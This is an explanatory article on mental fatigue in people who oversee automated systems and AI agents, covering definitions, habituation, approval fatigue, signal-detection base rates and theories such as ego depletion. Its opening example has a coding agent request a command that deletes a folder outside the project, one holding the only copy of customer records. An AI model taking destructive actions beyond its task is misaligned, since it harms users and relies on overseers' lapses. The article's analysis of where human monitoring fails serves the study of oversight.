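# Mental Fatigue and Human Oversight of Automated Systems and AI

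## What mental fatigue is and what overseers do

Mental fatigue is a temporary state caused by long or demanding mental work. People feel tired and reluctant to continue, and sometimes they also work worse. It matters for human oversight, which means monitoring, checking, approving, correcting or stopping what an automated system does. Pilots and control-room operators have long done this kind of work. Many software developers now do it too when they supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction.

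Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a web application to a newer database. The agent can change files and run commands on her computer, but she must allow or deny each command at a prompt before it runs. She allows it to list a folder, run the tests, and run them again. After ninety minutes and sixty harmless commands, a prompt appears for a command that would delete a folder outside the project, one that holds the only copy of some customer records. She allows it as quickly as the others. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval in this way by default until August 2026, when the company began to hand most such decisions to an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a prompt for a dangerous command replaced an ordinary one.

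The obvious explanation is that she was tired, which could mean several things. She may have wanted a rest, become worse at reading a command and predicting its effect, slept badly, been bored, or been trying to follow two other agents at the same time. Or she may not have been tired at all, and had stopped reacting to the prompt because it had been harmless sixty times in a row. The remedy depends on the cause. A coffee break does little for someone who has learned that the prompt never matters, while someone who has been awake for twenty hours needs more than a redesigned prompt.

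### Feeling, performance and the body

Researchers look for mental fatigue in how people feel, how well they perform, and what their bodies and brains do. *Brain endurance training as a strategy for reducing mental fatigue* (André, Audiffren and Englert, 2025) gives an example of each: the task seems to take more effort, errors become more frequent, and heart rate or activity in certain brain regions increases. Researchers often use time on task, meaning how long a person has been doing a task without a break, in place of these signs because it is easy to record, but it is only a possible cause of fatigue.

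The three aspects do not always change together. A reviewer might check forty code changes in the morning and forty more in the late afternoon, with ten faults in each batch. She finds nine faults each time, but rates her tiredness at 2 out of 10 in the morning and 8 in the afternoon. Her colleague feels fine all day, but finds nine faults in the morning and six in the afternoon.

Skau, Sundberg and Kuhn (2021) define separate terms for these two cases in *A Proposal for a Unifying Set of Definitions of Fatigue*. The reviewer has only the *sensation of fatigue*, which is a felt need for rest or a felt mismatch between effort and performance. Her colleague has only *fatigability*, which is a drop in a performance measure, relative to a reference value, over a period of doing the task. Skau and colleagues considered a general definition that would count either one as "fatigue" but advised against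 it, because readers could not then tell which of the two a study had measured.

Their definition of fatigability requires performance to fall. Someone who would normally improve with practice but instead stays level does not qualify, even if tiredness has cancelled out the entire gain. This is a limitation for research on oversight, where people are often still learning the job as they tire.

An older tradition in ergonomics, the study of how work fits the people who do it, defines mental fatigue in terms of impairment. *Ergonomic principles related to mental workload* (2017), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls it a "temporary impairment of mental and physical functional efficiency" that depends on how intense the preceding mental strain was, how long it lasted and how it was spread over time. ISO counts a worse ratio of performance to effort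 as a sign of impairment, so the exhausted reviewer who still finds nine faults in the afternoon is fatigued by this definition if finding them took twice the concentration. Her results alone would not show the extra effort.

Activity in frontal brain regions can rise before accuracy or speed gets clearly worse, according to *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery* (Monai, 2026), and researchers tend to interpret the rise as compensation. But mental fatigue has no agreed bodily marker to check such readings against. *Emotion Regulation, Effort and Fatigue* (Lewczuk, Wizła and colleagues, 2022) notes that the markers for physical fatigue are better established, and that most studies of mental fatigue rely on self-reports and performance.

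Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026) object in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue* that researchers interpret a change in pupil size or in the brain's electrical activity according to what they asked volunteers to rate. Researchers who asked only about mental fatigue treat the change as a sign of mental fatigue, but they might have treated the same change as a sign of boredom if they had asked about boredom instead. The same problem applies to a drop in performance, which low motivation or sleepiness could also cause.

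These arguments leave a fairly loose definition of mental fatigue as a temporary state caused by long or demanding mental work. It involves changes in feeling, performance or brain activity, which need not occur together. Claiming that overseers "get fatigued" is therefore incomplete without specifying which change was observed and what else could have caused it.

### States that pass for fatigue

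Sleepiness is a propensity to fall asleep, and usually only sleep resolves it. Fatigue signals a need for rest, with or without sleep. *Development and validation of the tiredness identification index* (Reeve, Sheaves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two this way, and its questionnaire has "tiredness" in the title because English speakers use the word for both. A night operator who starts her shift after three hours of sleep is sleepy, but she has not yet done any mental work that could have fatigued her. A lawyer who has compared contract clauses since breakfast may be too fatigued by noon to face another clause, yet unable to nap. Most people are both sleepy and fatigued at the end of a long day, so the time of day matters a lot in any study of long work.

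**Boredom** is harder to separate from mental fatigue because it also grows with time on task and feels like tiredness. ISO's standard distinguishes them by how people recover. Mental fatigue needs rest, whereas "fatigue-like states", which come from situations with little variety, disappear quickly when the task or surroundings change. A plant operator who is listless after two hours of watching steady gauges was bored if a puzzling fault to diagnose makes him wide awake. If he had spent those two hours diagnosing faults, another one would have done little to revive him. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Mental satiation* reproduces an ISO definition of a more agitated state related to boredom, in which a person emotionally rejects a repetitive task because it seems to be getting nowhere.

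The criterion does not separate fatigue from fatigue-like states as cleanly as it seems to. According to ISO's note on monotony, one of the fatigue-like states, recovery does not necessarily come at once when the task changes. The standard also classes "reduced vigilance", which it associates with watching radar screens and instrument panels, as a fatigue-like state rather than as fatigue. Other researchers use the term "passive fatigue" for the result of long monitoring with little to do. Part of the dispute over whether monitoring fatigues people is therefore about how to classify the same condition.

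**High workload** means having too much to handle at the moment. Suppose a well-rested developer is running six agents, and four of them request a decision within the same minute. She misses something in one of the requests because she has more to take in than she can process. If five of the agents stop, her performance recovers straight away. Fatigue may remain after the workload drops, so that even a single easy request feels like too much. In ISO's vocabulary, the outside demands are *mental stress*, their immediate effect within the person is *mental strain*, and fatigue is one possible consequence of the strain. Other consequences include learning and a warming-up effect that makes the work easier soon after the start. "Workload" is an umbrella term in the standard, with no technical meaning of its own.

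**Burnout** develops over a much longer time. The World Health Organization's (WHO) classification of diseases defines it as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed (*Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"*, 2019). Its features are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a reduced sense of being effective at work. WHO classes it as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. A content moderator who is worn out on Friday but recovered by Monday was fatigued. If she comes back from two weeks' holiday already drained and convinced that the work is pointless, burnout is more likely.

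When people talk about AI agents, they most often confuse fatigue with **habituation**, a simple form of learning in which the response to a repeated stimulus weakens. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from a 2009 paper by the psychologist Catharine Rankin and colleagues, excludes weakening caused by tired muscles or senses. Biologists can tell the two apart in animals by applying a sudden jolt. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, fruit flies jump at a smell, but jump less as the smell is repeated. The experimenters then shake the flies hard and present the smell again. If the jump response returns immediately, it was habituated, because a fatigued response could not recover that quickly.

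The jolt test has a rough equivalent in the developer's case. Suppose the sixty-first prompt had appeared in red, in an unfamiliar layout, with the folder's name at the top. If she had stopped, read it and refused, then her ability to judge commands was intact, and habituation is the likelier explanation for what she did in the original story. This would not be proof, and the test is much less decisive for people than for flies. The definition of habituation excludes sensory and motor fatigue, but mental fatigue is neither, and a mentally fatigued person can often pull herself together for a moment when something looks serious.

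This is why the phrase *approval fatigue* needs care. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses it to mean that people who keep clicking "approve" over time "stop paying close attention to what they're approving." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as what happens when users *habituate* to confirmation prompts. Both describe people approving repeated requests with less and less scrutiny. The word "fatigue" suggests a cause that neither establishes.

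### Three kinds of oversight

Law and company policy tend to treat oversight as one activity. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, summarise the European Union's AI Act as expecting the overseers of high-risk systems to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and intervene or override where necessary. They object that such rules do not address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. That surely depends on which kind of oversight the person is doing. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, distinguish four forms of oversight among software developers. Two of them, setting limits in advance and planning jointly with the agent, happen before the agent starts work. Once it is running, a person can watch it, approve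 its actions one by one, or check what it has produced.

*Watching a running system* is the job of an operator monitoring gauges or a developer following an agent's steps as they appear. The system sets the pace, and the watcher has to stay attentive through long stretches when nothing requires a response. The watcher also has to remember what normal looks like, keep track of what the system is doing, and decide when something odd is worth an interruption. AI agents may also produce far too much to watch. Mitchell and colleagues list reasoning text, tool choices, changes of plan and messages between components, all of which appear faster than anyone can read them.

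*Approving single actions* breaks the overseer's work into small pieces. Each request interrupts her, and to answer it properly she has to recall what she asked for, what the agent has done so far and what it plans to do next, then judge the action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that developers weigh how far the action reaches, how risky it is, whether it fits the task, how familiar the agent is, and whether it is running somewhere it can do damage. Little of this appears on the screen. As *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, a prompt typically shows a command but not its effects on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks like routine installation, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. An overseer can therefore approve the wrong action even when she is paying full attention. One developer told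 Salerno and colleagues that reading and deciding on each request "really is exhausting", but this describes how he felt and doesn't show whether his decisions got worse.

*Checking finished work* lets the overseer set her own pace. She can reread a passage, take a walk, or leave the second half until tomorrow, which someone watching a live process cannot do. But she has to search a large amount of plausible material for faults that may not be there. She needs to remember the original request, know how the new piece fits with everything around it, and understand the subject well enough to recognise a mistake in a text or program that has no single correct version. She cannot see some problems at all, such as an agent reaching a correct result by an unacceptable route. She also learns of harmful actions, such as deleting customer records, too late to prevent them.

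Developers who use agents often do all three in one afternoon, on top of the work they wanted the agent for.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

In any form of oversight, a single decision has four possible outcomes. Blocking a dangerous command is a *hit*, and allowing one is a *miss*. Blocking a harmless command is a *false alarm*, and allowing one is a *correct rejection*, because the overseer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which something really is wrong.

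Base rates in oversight are usually low, which makes accuracy a misleading measure. If an agent makes 200 requests and 2 are dangerous, the base rate is 1%. An overseer who allows all of them without reading any makes the right decision on 198 of them, so her accuracy is 99% even though her hit rate, the share of dangerous requests she catches, is zero.

A more careful overseer blocks one of the two dangerous commands, along with 10 of the 198 harmless ones. Her hit rate is 50% and her false-alarm rate is about 5%. Her accuracy, 189 out of 200, is lower than that of the person who read nothing, and only one of her 11 refusals is justified. If 40 of the 200 requests were dangerous, the same two rates would give 20 hits and 8 false alarms, so most of her refusals would be justified. When danger is rare, most of the requests that even a competent overseer refuses are harmless, and each of those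 refusals delays her own work.

A falling hit rate is also ambiguous. It can mean that an overseer has become worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones (her *sensitivity* has dropped), or that she now wants more evidence before she objects (her *response criterion* has moved). Telling these apart requires both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate, early and late in the session. The developer's approval of the sixty-first command is a single miss, which isn't enough to show which of these changes occurred, if either.

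## Why mental work tires people

A muscle that works hard enough eventually stops functioning, but André, Audiffren and Baumeister (2019) observe in *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* that no experiment has shown mental fatigue going that far. Someone who is tired of checking contracts can usually check one more if the reward is large enough. A theory of mental fatigue therefore has to explain why people want to stop long before they are unable to continue.

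Most theories of mental fatigue centre on *cognitive control*, which means deliberately directing attention and action despite habit or distraction. An overseer exercises it when she reads the sixty-first command properly even though the first sixty were harmless. Psychologists disagree about whether cognitive control tires people because it uses up a resource, keeps the mind from more rewarding activities, or leaves by-products in the brain that make further control harder.

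### A resource that runs out

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, and they called the depleted state *ego depletion*. Resisting a biscuit, hiding annoyance and concentrating on a dull report would all use the same supply, so doing one would leave less for the others. Researchers usually test this with two tasks in a row. For example, half of the volunteers might watch a sad film while hiding their sadness, and the other half just watch it. Everyone then does an unrelated task that also requires self-control. If the volunteers who hid their sadness do worse, the proposed explanation is that they had less of the resource left.

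An early meta-analysis of many such experiments found a medium-sized effect. Later meta-analyses questioned its size, and even its existence, and found signs of possible bias. In response, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues ran one standard two-task procedure with 2,141 people in 23 laboratories (*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 2016). On average, the rested group did better than the depleted group by 0.04 standard deviations (d = 0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). With a difference that small, a randomly chosen rested person would beat a randomly chosen depleted person about 51% of the time. At the top of the interval, the figure would still be only 54%.

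Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that earlier research had not used this task much. According to Discover's *the end of ego depletion theory*, this was a fair objection, but they would probably not have questioned the task if the results had been positive. Vohs then led a larger test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), in which 36 laboratories each ran one of two procedures, with 3,531 people in total. The effect was d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30.

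There is still some weak evidence of depletion. When Vohs and colleagues included the participants they had originally excluded, the effect rose to d = 0.08 and became statistically significant. It also seemed larger among people who reported more fatigue. These analyses were exploratory, though, and people who reported more fatigue may also have cared less about the experiment. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) covers 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. Participants first took the Stroop test, in which they named the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and then did a task that required them to look away from a sudden target. The effect was d = 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding people who might have been responding at random. An effect of that size is hard for a single laboratory to distinguish from zero.

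All this is strong evidence against the claim that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weakens people, but it leaves open what happens to a reviewer after seven hours. A short first task may not have tired anyone, in which case there was no fatigue to carry over to the second. *Operational drift* (2026), a commentary on research into whether nature restores attention, similarly argues that attention tasks of 5 to 10 minutes may bore people rather than fatigue them. But this defence of Baumeister's theory also undermines much of its supporters' evidence, which came from short tasks too.

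In longer experiments, people also get hungry, bored and closer to bedtime, so researchers need a comparison group that spends the same hours on something easier. Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, lengthened the tiring work about tenfold, to more than six hours. Their volunteers did easy or hard versions of the same tasks for a day, and only those who did the hard versions became more inclined to take a smaller reward immediately over a larger one later. Activity also fell in a part of the brain involved in cognitive control. Some effect of hours of hard work does seem to carry over, whether or not it is a shortage.

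Nobody has established what resource mental work would deplete. Glucose was an early candidate. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) object, in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, that the brain's total energy use is commonly thought to stay roughly constant whatever a person is thinking about. They add that a general fuel shortage should affect vision as much as self-control, yet people do not become exhausted from seeing.

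André and colleagues, including Baumeister, concede that resource models never clearly defined what runs out. They propose instead that a network of brain regions generates control signals, and that heavy use weakens the connections within it, which then need time to recover. A person who wants to maintain the same standard must recruit more of the network, and feels this as greater effort. This would fit a reviewer who still finds nine out of ten faults in the afternoon but is exhausted by it. In this version, the limited resource is a capacity that declines with use, which is easier to reconcile with the biology but quite far from the original idea.

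### Better things to do

*An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues, 2013) explains mental effort without assuming that a resource runs out. Cognitive control can serve only a few tasks at once, so a reviewer reading a contract cannot also plan her holiday. The value of the best alternative she gives up is the *opportunity cost* of reading. On this account, the feeling of effort is her experience of that cost, and it pushes her to give the contract less attention. Hard tasks feel more effortful than easy ones partly because they leave less room for daydreaming. Work also becomes more tiring over time if the reward stays fixed while the alternatives become more attractive to her.

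Suppose the reviewer is checking an AI agent's code changes. One change in 100 has a serious fault, she catches 80% of the faults in the changes she reads, and each catch saves $500. The expected value of a check is

0.01 × 0.80 × $500 = $4.00.

Each check also costs her what the same attention would have been worth elsewhere. The first costs $1.00, and each further check costs five cents more because messages are piling up and her mind keeps returning to them. The sixty-first check costs $4.00 and breaks even. After that she loses by checking, so she begins to approve changes unread, even though she could still read them as well as she did in the morning.

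She would stop at a different point if the costs or benefits changed. If each catch saved $1,000, a check would be worth $8.00 and she would keep going until the 140th. Taking away her phone might lower the cost of every check by a dollar, which would get her through another twenty. If twenty clean changes convinced her that only one in 200 was faulty, a check would be worth only $2.00 and she would stop after those twenty. An observer might think she was tired, when she had actually revised her estimate of the risk. And if she received only a tenth of the $500 benefit and her employer got the rest, a check would be worth 40 cents to her, less than the cost of the first one.

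The main evidence for this account is that even exhausted people often perform better when the reward goes up, which they could hardly do if they had lost the ability to do the task. Yu, Mückschel and Beste (2022), in *Superior frontal regions reflect the dynamics of task engagement*, also interpret their results in Kurzban's terms. They gave 27 people a task that combined working memory with holding back responses, and measured how much the pupil widened when the task called for a response, which researchers use as a sign of engagement. Over four sessions, this widening shrank from 0.070 to 0.052 millimetres. Slow rhythmic activity in frontal brain regions also declined. Performance changed less, and unevenly. The hit rate dropped from 92.0% in the second session to 90.1% in the third. Either withdrawal of effort or a weakened control network would produce this pattern.

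The account explains fatigue from longer tasks less well. *Feeling the force* (Otto, Zijlstra and Goebel, 2018) points out that the evidence Kurzban and colleagues reviewed came from tasks of about 20 minutes. It contrasts this evidence with an experiment in which Gergelyfi and colleagues had people solve Sudoku puzzles for two hours and repeatedly measured their fatigue and motivation. Performance got worse as fatigue grew, but neither change was related to motivation, and larger rewards did not help. If the volunteers had just found better uses for their attention, larger rewards should have drawn some of it back to the puzzles.

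Wiehler and colleagues raise two other objections. The brain could switch to a better activity without producing a feeling of tiredness, and people with depression or burnout are often too fatigued to enjoy the alternatives that fatigue supposedly directs them towards. The first objection is weaker, because the feeling of tiredness might simply be how the brain makes the switch. Emergencies are also hard for the account to explain. André and colleagues note that the opportunity cost is close to zero when only one response can prevent immediate death. Taken alone, the account therefore implies that an operator who spends hours fighting a reactor fault should hardly tire.

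### Control that becomes more expensive

Wiehler and colleagues agree that people weigh mental effort against benefits, but attribute the increase in effort to brain chemistry. Cognitive control relies heavily on the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front and sides of the brain. Neurons there release glutamate, a chemical that excites other neurons. The brain needs glutamate inside its cells, but too much in the fluid outside them disrupts signalling and can be toxic. If hard thinking releases glutamate faster than the brain can clear it, making control more effortful would help limit the build-up.

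To test this, they had 40 people respond to letters on a screen for six and a quarter hours. In one task, people classified each letter as a vowel or consonant, or as upper or lower case, depending on its colour. In the other, they judged whether each letter matched an earlier one. The 24 people in the hard group switched rules 12 times in every 24 letters in the first task, and compared each letter with the one three places back in the second. The 16 in the easy group switched rules once in every 24 letters, and compared each letter with the one just before it. Everyone saw about 8,400 letters. Hours of work could not explain a difference between the groups, and boredom should, if anything, have been worse in the easy group.

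Both groups stayed above 80% correct all day. Accuracy slipped a little and reported tiredness rose, with no detectable difference between the groups in how fast either changed. The groups did differ in their choices about money. After every 24 letters, people chose between €50 and a smaller reward. The €50 came with a longer wait, a harder mental task, more strenuous cycling or worse odds in a lottery, while the smaller reward involved little or no wait, effort or risk. The researchers had adjusted the amounts so that each person began the day choosing the smaller reward about half the time. As the day went on, the hard group increasingly preferred the smaller reward, except in the lottery, while the easy group did not. The hard group was no quicker to choose, so they were not just rushing.

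Wiehler and colleagues suggest that performance on the letters held up because correct answers earned a definite sum, whereas the benefit of choosing carefully was hard to estimate. An overseer's benefit from reading one more command is also hard to estimate, so she might stop reading carefully while her other work still looked fine. That is an extrapolation from choices about cash and exercise bikes. The hard group also rated themselves no more tired than the easy group did, which complicates the fatigue explanation. Perhaps the ratings missed a real difference, since neither group knew what the other was doing, or perhaps the choices measured something other than what people ordinarily mean by fatigue.

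The glutamate evidence is weaker than the evidence about choices. The researchers used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the concentration of chemicals in living tissue. By the end of the day, the hard group had more glutamate in the lateral prefrontal cortex than the easy group, with no difference in a visual region used for comparison. But the groups differed because glutamate had fallen in the easy group, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that adjusting to the scanner had raised everyone's level in the morning. The hard group did show a rise in how freely glutamate and the related chemical glutamine moved through the tissue, and people with a larger rise tended to shift their choices more (r = 0.43). Wiehler and colleagues interpreted the rise as glutamate gathering outside the cells, where molecules move faster.

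Möller (2022), in *Considerations on gradual glutamate accumulation related to cognitive task performance*, argues that the scan cannot show this. The difference between the groups was about 10%, or roughly 1 millimolar averaged over the tissue. Fluid outside the cells takes up only about a fifth of the volume, so if all the extra glutamate were in that fluid, its concentration would be around 5 millimolar. The normal level there is about 0.003 millimolar, and a few hundredths of a millimolar can kill neurons within minutes, so the volunteers would have suffered brain damage. The scan also could not detect a safe increase, because the signal would rise by only about 0.15% even if every synapse released its glutamate at once.

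The scan therefore probably detected glutamate inside cells, where it is also involved in energy production. The change in movement could have come from glutamine, which is harmless and hard to tell apart from glutamate at that scanner's strength. Möller also notes that nobody was scanned before the work began. The easy task may have become automatic over the day, so that the brain's energy demand, and glutamate with it, gradually fell. These objections don't affect the shift in choices, which still needs an explanation. Möller considers it plausible that control exhausts some metabolic resource, an alternative that Wiehler and colleagues had also considered. That explanation would be closer to Baumeister's.

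Scans can show what accompanies fatigue, but not what causes it. In *Causal role of lateral prefrontal cortex in mental effort and fatigue*, Soutschek and Tobler (2020) interfered with this region directly. They gave 60 volunteers 40 seconds of magnetic pulses, which dampen activity in the brain tissue underneath for up to an hour. Half received the pulses over the left prefrontal cortex and half, for comparison, over the top of the head. Each person then completed 24 rounds. In each round, they did a 30-second memory task, then chose between 1 Swiss franc for passively watching letters and a larger sum, from 1.10 to 2.50 francs, for doing the memory task again at the same difficulty.

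At first, the people with a dampened prefrontal cortex were *less* willing to work for money. But the comparison group became more reluctant to take on the hardest version as the rounds went by, and the dampened group did not. The dampened group also rated themselves as less tired at the end. Soutschek and Tobler described the choices with the formula

value of working = reward − (k + φ × log(1 + effort so far)) × (effort required now)²

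where k is a person's aversion to effort at the start and φ is how strongly the aversion grows with the work already done. The pulses raised k and lowered φ. Including φ improved the formula's fit only slightly, from an R² of 0.68 to 0.70, so accumulated effort explained little of what people chose.

Soutschek and Tobler think that the prefrontal cortex signals to the rest of the brain how much capacity is available. In their view, dampening it makes work seem too difficult at first, but also stops the estimate of capacity from falling as the work goes on. The lower fatigue would also fit the by-product account, because a less active region should produce less waste, but the experiment did not measure any chemicals. The volunteers did not rate their fatigue beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 24 rounds included only 12 minutes of the memory task, so it is doubtful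 that the results apply to a working day. The study is good evidence that the prefrontal cortex influences how tiring work feels, but it does not show why.

Work from 2026 has not confirmed the glutamate hypothesis. Monai agrees that the scan cannot locate the glutamate, and proposes a broader explanation involving potassium and other ions in the fluid around neurons. Long mental work might make it harder for cells to keep this fluid in the right state. Restoring it might take time, which could explain why people do not recover as soon as they stop working. The evidence comes largely from experiments on animals and slices of brain tissue, and Monai found no direct test of the idea during ordinary long mental work.

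*EEG-based frontal excitation/inhibition balance as an objective biomarker for cognitive fatigue* (2026) reports that people with multiple sclerosis or long COVID who felt more fatigued also had electrical activity suggesting greater excitation in frontal brain regions. Excess glutamate might cause that, but the evidence is indirect and concerns a chronic symptom rather than tiredness after work. *Operational drift* treats glutamate build-up as an established basis of fatigue, which is premature given Möller's calculation.

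### Rest, payment and a change of task

The accounts differ most clearly in what should help tired people. Offering payment should be the most informative test, but the evidence conflicts. Higher rewards can improve exhausted people's performance, but they did not help the Sudoku players. Unless those rewards were too small to matter, this result is a problem for Kurzban's account and for Wiehler's, in which a large enough benefit can still make effort worthwhile when people are tired.

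Switching to an equally demanding task could help distinguish between the theories. Suppose a reviewer who is tired of contracts regains her energy when she starts debugging a program. This would be hard to explain with Baumeister's original theory, in which both tasks draw on the same supply, but easy to explain with Kurzban's if she finds debugging more rewarding. As for rest, Wiehler and colleagues note that glutamate concentrations fall during sleep, but that researchers still need to find out how these concentrations recover after hard mental work.

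| Account | Rest | Payment | Change of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limited resource runs out (Baumeister and colleagues) | Helps as the resource recovers, even if the rest is dull | Cannot refill the supply, so helps little once it is low | No relief if the new task also needs self-control |
| Other activities become more worthwhile (Kurzban and colleagues) | Helps if it satisfies a competing wish, such as reading messages | Restores effort immediately if it is large enough | Relief if the new task is more rewarding, even if it is equally hard |
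| By-products make control costlier (Wiehler and colleagues) | Helps gradually as the brain clears them, perhaps mainly during sleep | Can outweigh the higher cost but does not lower it | Relief only if the new task needs less cognitive control |

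## How fatigue impairs thinking

To study how fatigue affects thinking, researchers first have to tire people. Some give volunteers one demanding task for hours and compare their performance at the end with their performance at the beginning. This resembles a long shift, but practice, boredom and the time of day change along with fatigue, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Others give one group a demanding task and a comparison group an easier one, then test both on a new task. However, switching tasks may refresh people before researchers measure their fatigue.

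### Making people tired in a laboratory

*Approaches to inducing mental fatigue* (Goodman, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 experiments that took bodily measurements during tiring work and during a comparison activity. The tiring work was a version of the Stroop test in 38 of them. Most of the others used mental arithmetic, watching for certain letter sequences, or the "2-back" task, in which people judge whether each letter matches the one two places earlier. The work lasted from 4 to 100 minutes. The comparison activity was watching videos or similar material in 45 experiments and an easier mental task in 26.

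Videos are a convenient but imperfect control condition. Watching a nature film is more pleasant than naming ink colours, and that alone may make people try harder on the next task. An easier version of the same task avoids this problem, but it can be even more boring than the hard version.

Researchers usually check that a task was tiring by asking people how they feel. Many would prefer a bodily sign, which is harder to fake. In a review, Goodman and colleagues found that heart rate was slightly higher during the tiring task than during the comparison activity (by 0.23 standard deviations), and blood pressure was somewhat higher (by 0.40 to 0.47). Cortisol, glucose and lactate did not differ. The faster heartbeat could come from effort rather than fatigue, because doing arithmetic takes more effort than watching a film, even in the first minute. If fatigue were the cause, the difference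 should grow with the length of the task, but the review found no such relationship. The evidence was also poor, with 121 of 234 risk-of-bias ratings "high" and nearly all the rest "some concerns".

### Lapses and uneven attention

*Mental Fatigue* (Boksem, 2006) summarises the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's 1940s account of people who spent long periods in a simulated cockpit. As people tired, they let the instruments drift further before correcting them. They monitored course and speed but neglected the fuel gauge. Many of their actions were correct but came at the wrong time, and they blamed the equipment for their own errors.

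Boksem, Meijman and Lorist (2005) measured the lapses in *Effects of mental fatigue on attention*. Seventeen people watched a screen for three hours without a break. Pairs of letters flashed up about 8,000 times, for a twentieth of a second each time. People had to lift a finger when a letter they had memorised appeared on the diagonal they were supposed to watch. They missed 11.5% of these targets in the first 45 minutes and 19.7% in the last 45. Their average response time rose from 539 to 567 milliseconds. On a scale from 0 to 10, their aversion to continuing rose from 1.0 to 8.6.

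False alarms also rose, from 1.5% to 2.1%, so people had lost sensitivity and had not merely become more reluctant to respond.

In the brain recordings, one electrical response was at first much larger for letters on the relevant diagonal than for those on the other. By the end it was equally large for both, which suggests that performance may have declined because people could no longer ignore the irrelevant letters. Boksem and colleagues conclude that fatigue weakens deliberate attention and leaves people reacting to whatever appears. The behavioural results only partly support this, because false alarms to letters on the wrong diagonal did not increase faster than other false alarms. The study also had no comparison group, so boredom could explain some of the decline. A quarter of all displays contained a target, which makes the task very different from watching for one dangerous command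 in hundreds.

Fatigue also makes people's response times less consistent. In a two-hour experiment in Boksem's thesis, the average response time rose by only 6%, from 457 to 485 milliseconds, but the standard deviation rose by 20%, from 121 to 145 milliseconds. The standard deviation was even higher twenty minutes before the end. A reviewer whose average time per command has hardly changed might therefore be reading some commands promptly and staring at others without taking them in.

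### Planning and changing course

An overseer has to notice when her picture of the situation is out of date. For example, she may keep reading an agent's changes as fixes to a display bug after it has started to edit the payment code. Dimitri van der Linden and colleagues tested something similar in *Mental fatigue and the control of cognitive processes* (2003). After two hours of demanding work, people took the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which they work out a rule for sorting cards from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule then changes without warning. They also did the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. According to a later paper, *Mental fatigue disturbs local processing more than global processing*, the tired people more often persisted with a sorting rule that had stopped working. Boksem writes that van der Linden's experiments also found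 planning difficulties.

In a simpler test, Lorist, Klein and colleagues (2000), in *Mental fatigue and task control*, had people switch between two known rules on every second trial for two hours. Errors increased gradually throughout. Response times stayed steady for about an hour and then rose suddenly, which suggests that people first gave up accuracy to maintain speed, and later gave up some speed too.

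Petruo, Mückschel and Beste (2018), in *On the role of the prefrontal cortex in fatigue effects*, had 34 people switch between rules, in one condition with a cue showing which rule to apply and in the other by remembering when to switch. Averaged over both conditions, people responded 59 milliseconds more slowly after a switch than after a repetition in the first part of the session, and 111 milliseconds more slowly in the last of three parts. This difference grew more when they had to rely on memory.

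About half of the increase in the memory condition came from practice, so switching did not become twice as hard. People got faster when the rule stayed the same and slower when it changed, by roughly the same amount, and fatigue can explain only the slowing. The extra errors caused by switching also increased, but only from 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. A developer who moves between agents would barely notice effects of this size in a single decision. Persisting with the wrong idea, as van der Linden's card sorters did, would be a greater risk for her.

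Practice can completely hide a decline. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, people became worse at holding back responses late in the session in the easier version of the task, but in the harder version they improved after the first session, presumably because they were still learning.

### Noticing one's own mistakes

People often realise that they have pressed the wrong button a moment after pressing it. Boksem tested whether fatigue weakens this ability. For two hours, nineteen people pressed a button with the left hand when they saw one letter and with the right hand when they saw another. The letter could appear on either side of the screen, which tempted them to use the hand on that side. After a mistake, they had half a second to press the other button.

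The error rate rose from 9.2% in the first twenty minutes to 12.9% in the last twenty, while the share of errors that people corrected fell from 73% to 39%. Together, these changes roughly tripled the number of uncorrected errors, from about 2.5 per 100 responses (9.2 × 0.27) to about 7.9 (12.9 × 0.61).

People normally slow down a little after a mistake, as if to be more careful next time, but participants stopped doing this as they tired. An electrical signal that the brain produces within a fraction of a second of an error also shrank, from 9.5 to 3.5 microvolts.

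A similar experiment by some of the same researchers gave a more mixed result. In *Impaired cognitive control and reduced cingulate activity during mental fatigue*, Lorist, Boksem and Ridderinkhof (2005) had 15 women respond to a letter flanked by distracting letters, again for two hours. The brain's error signal shrank, and after half an hour the women no longer slowed down after mistakes. But they made no more errors at the end than at the beginning, and they corrected 78% of them throughout. Lorist and colleagues suggest that a quick correction is nearly automatic, because the brain continues to process the letter after the finger has moved, whereas becoming more careful afterwards takes deliberate control. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why corrections dropped so much in the other experiment.

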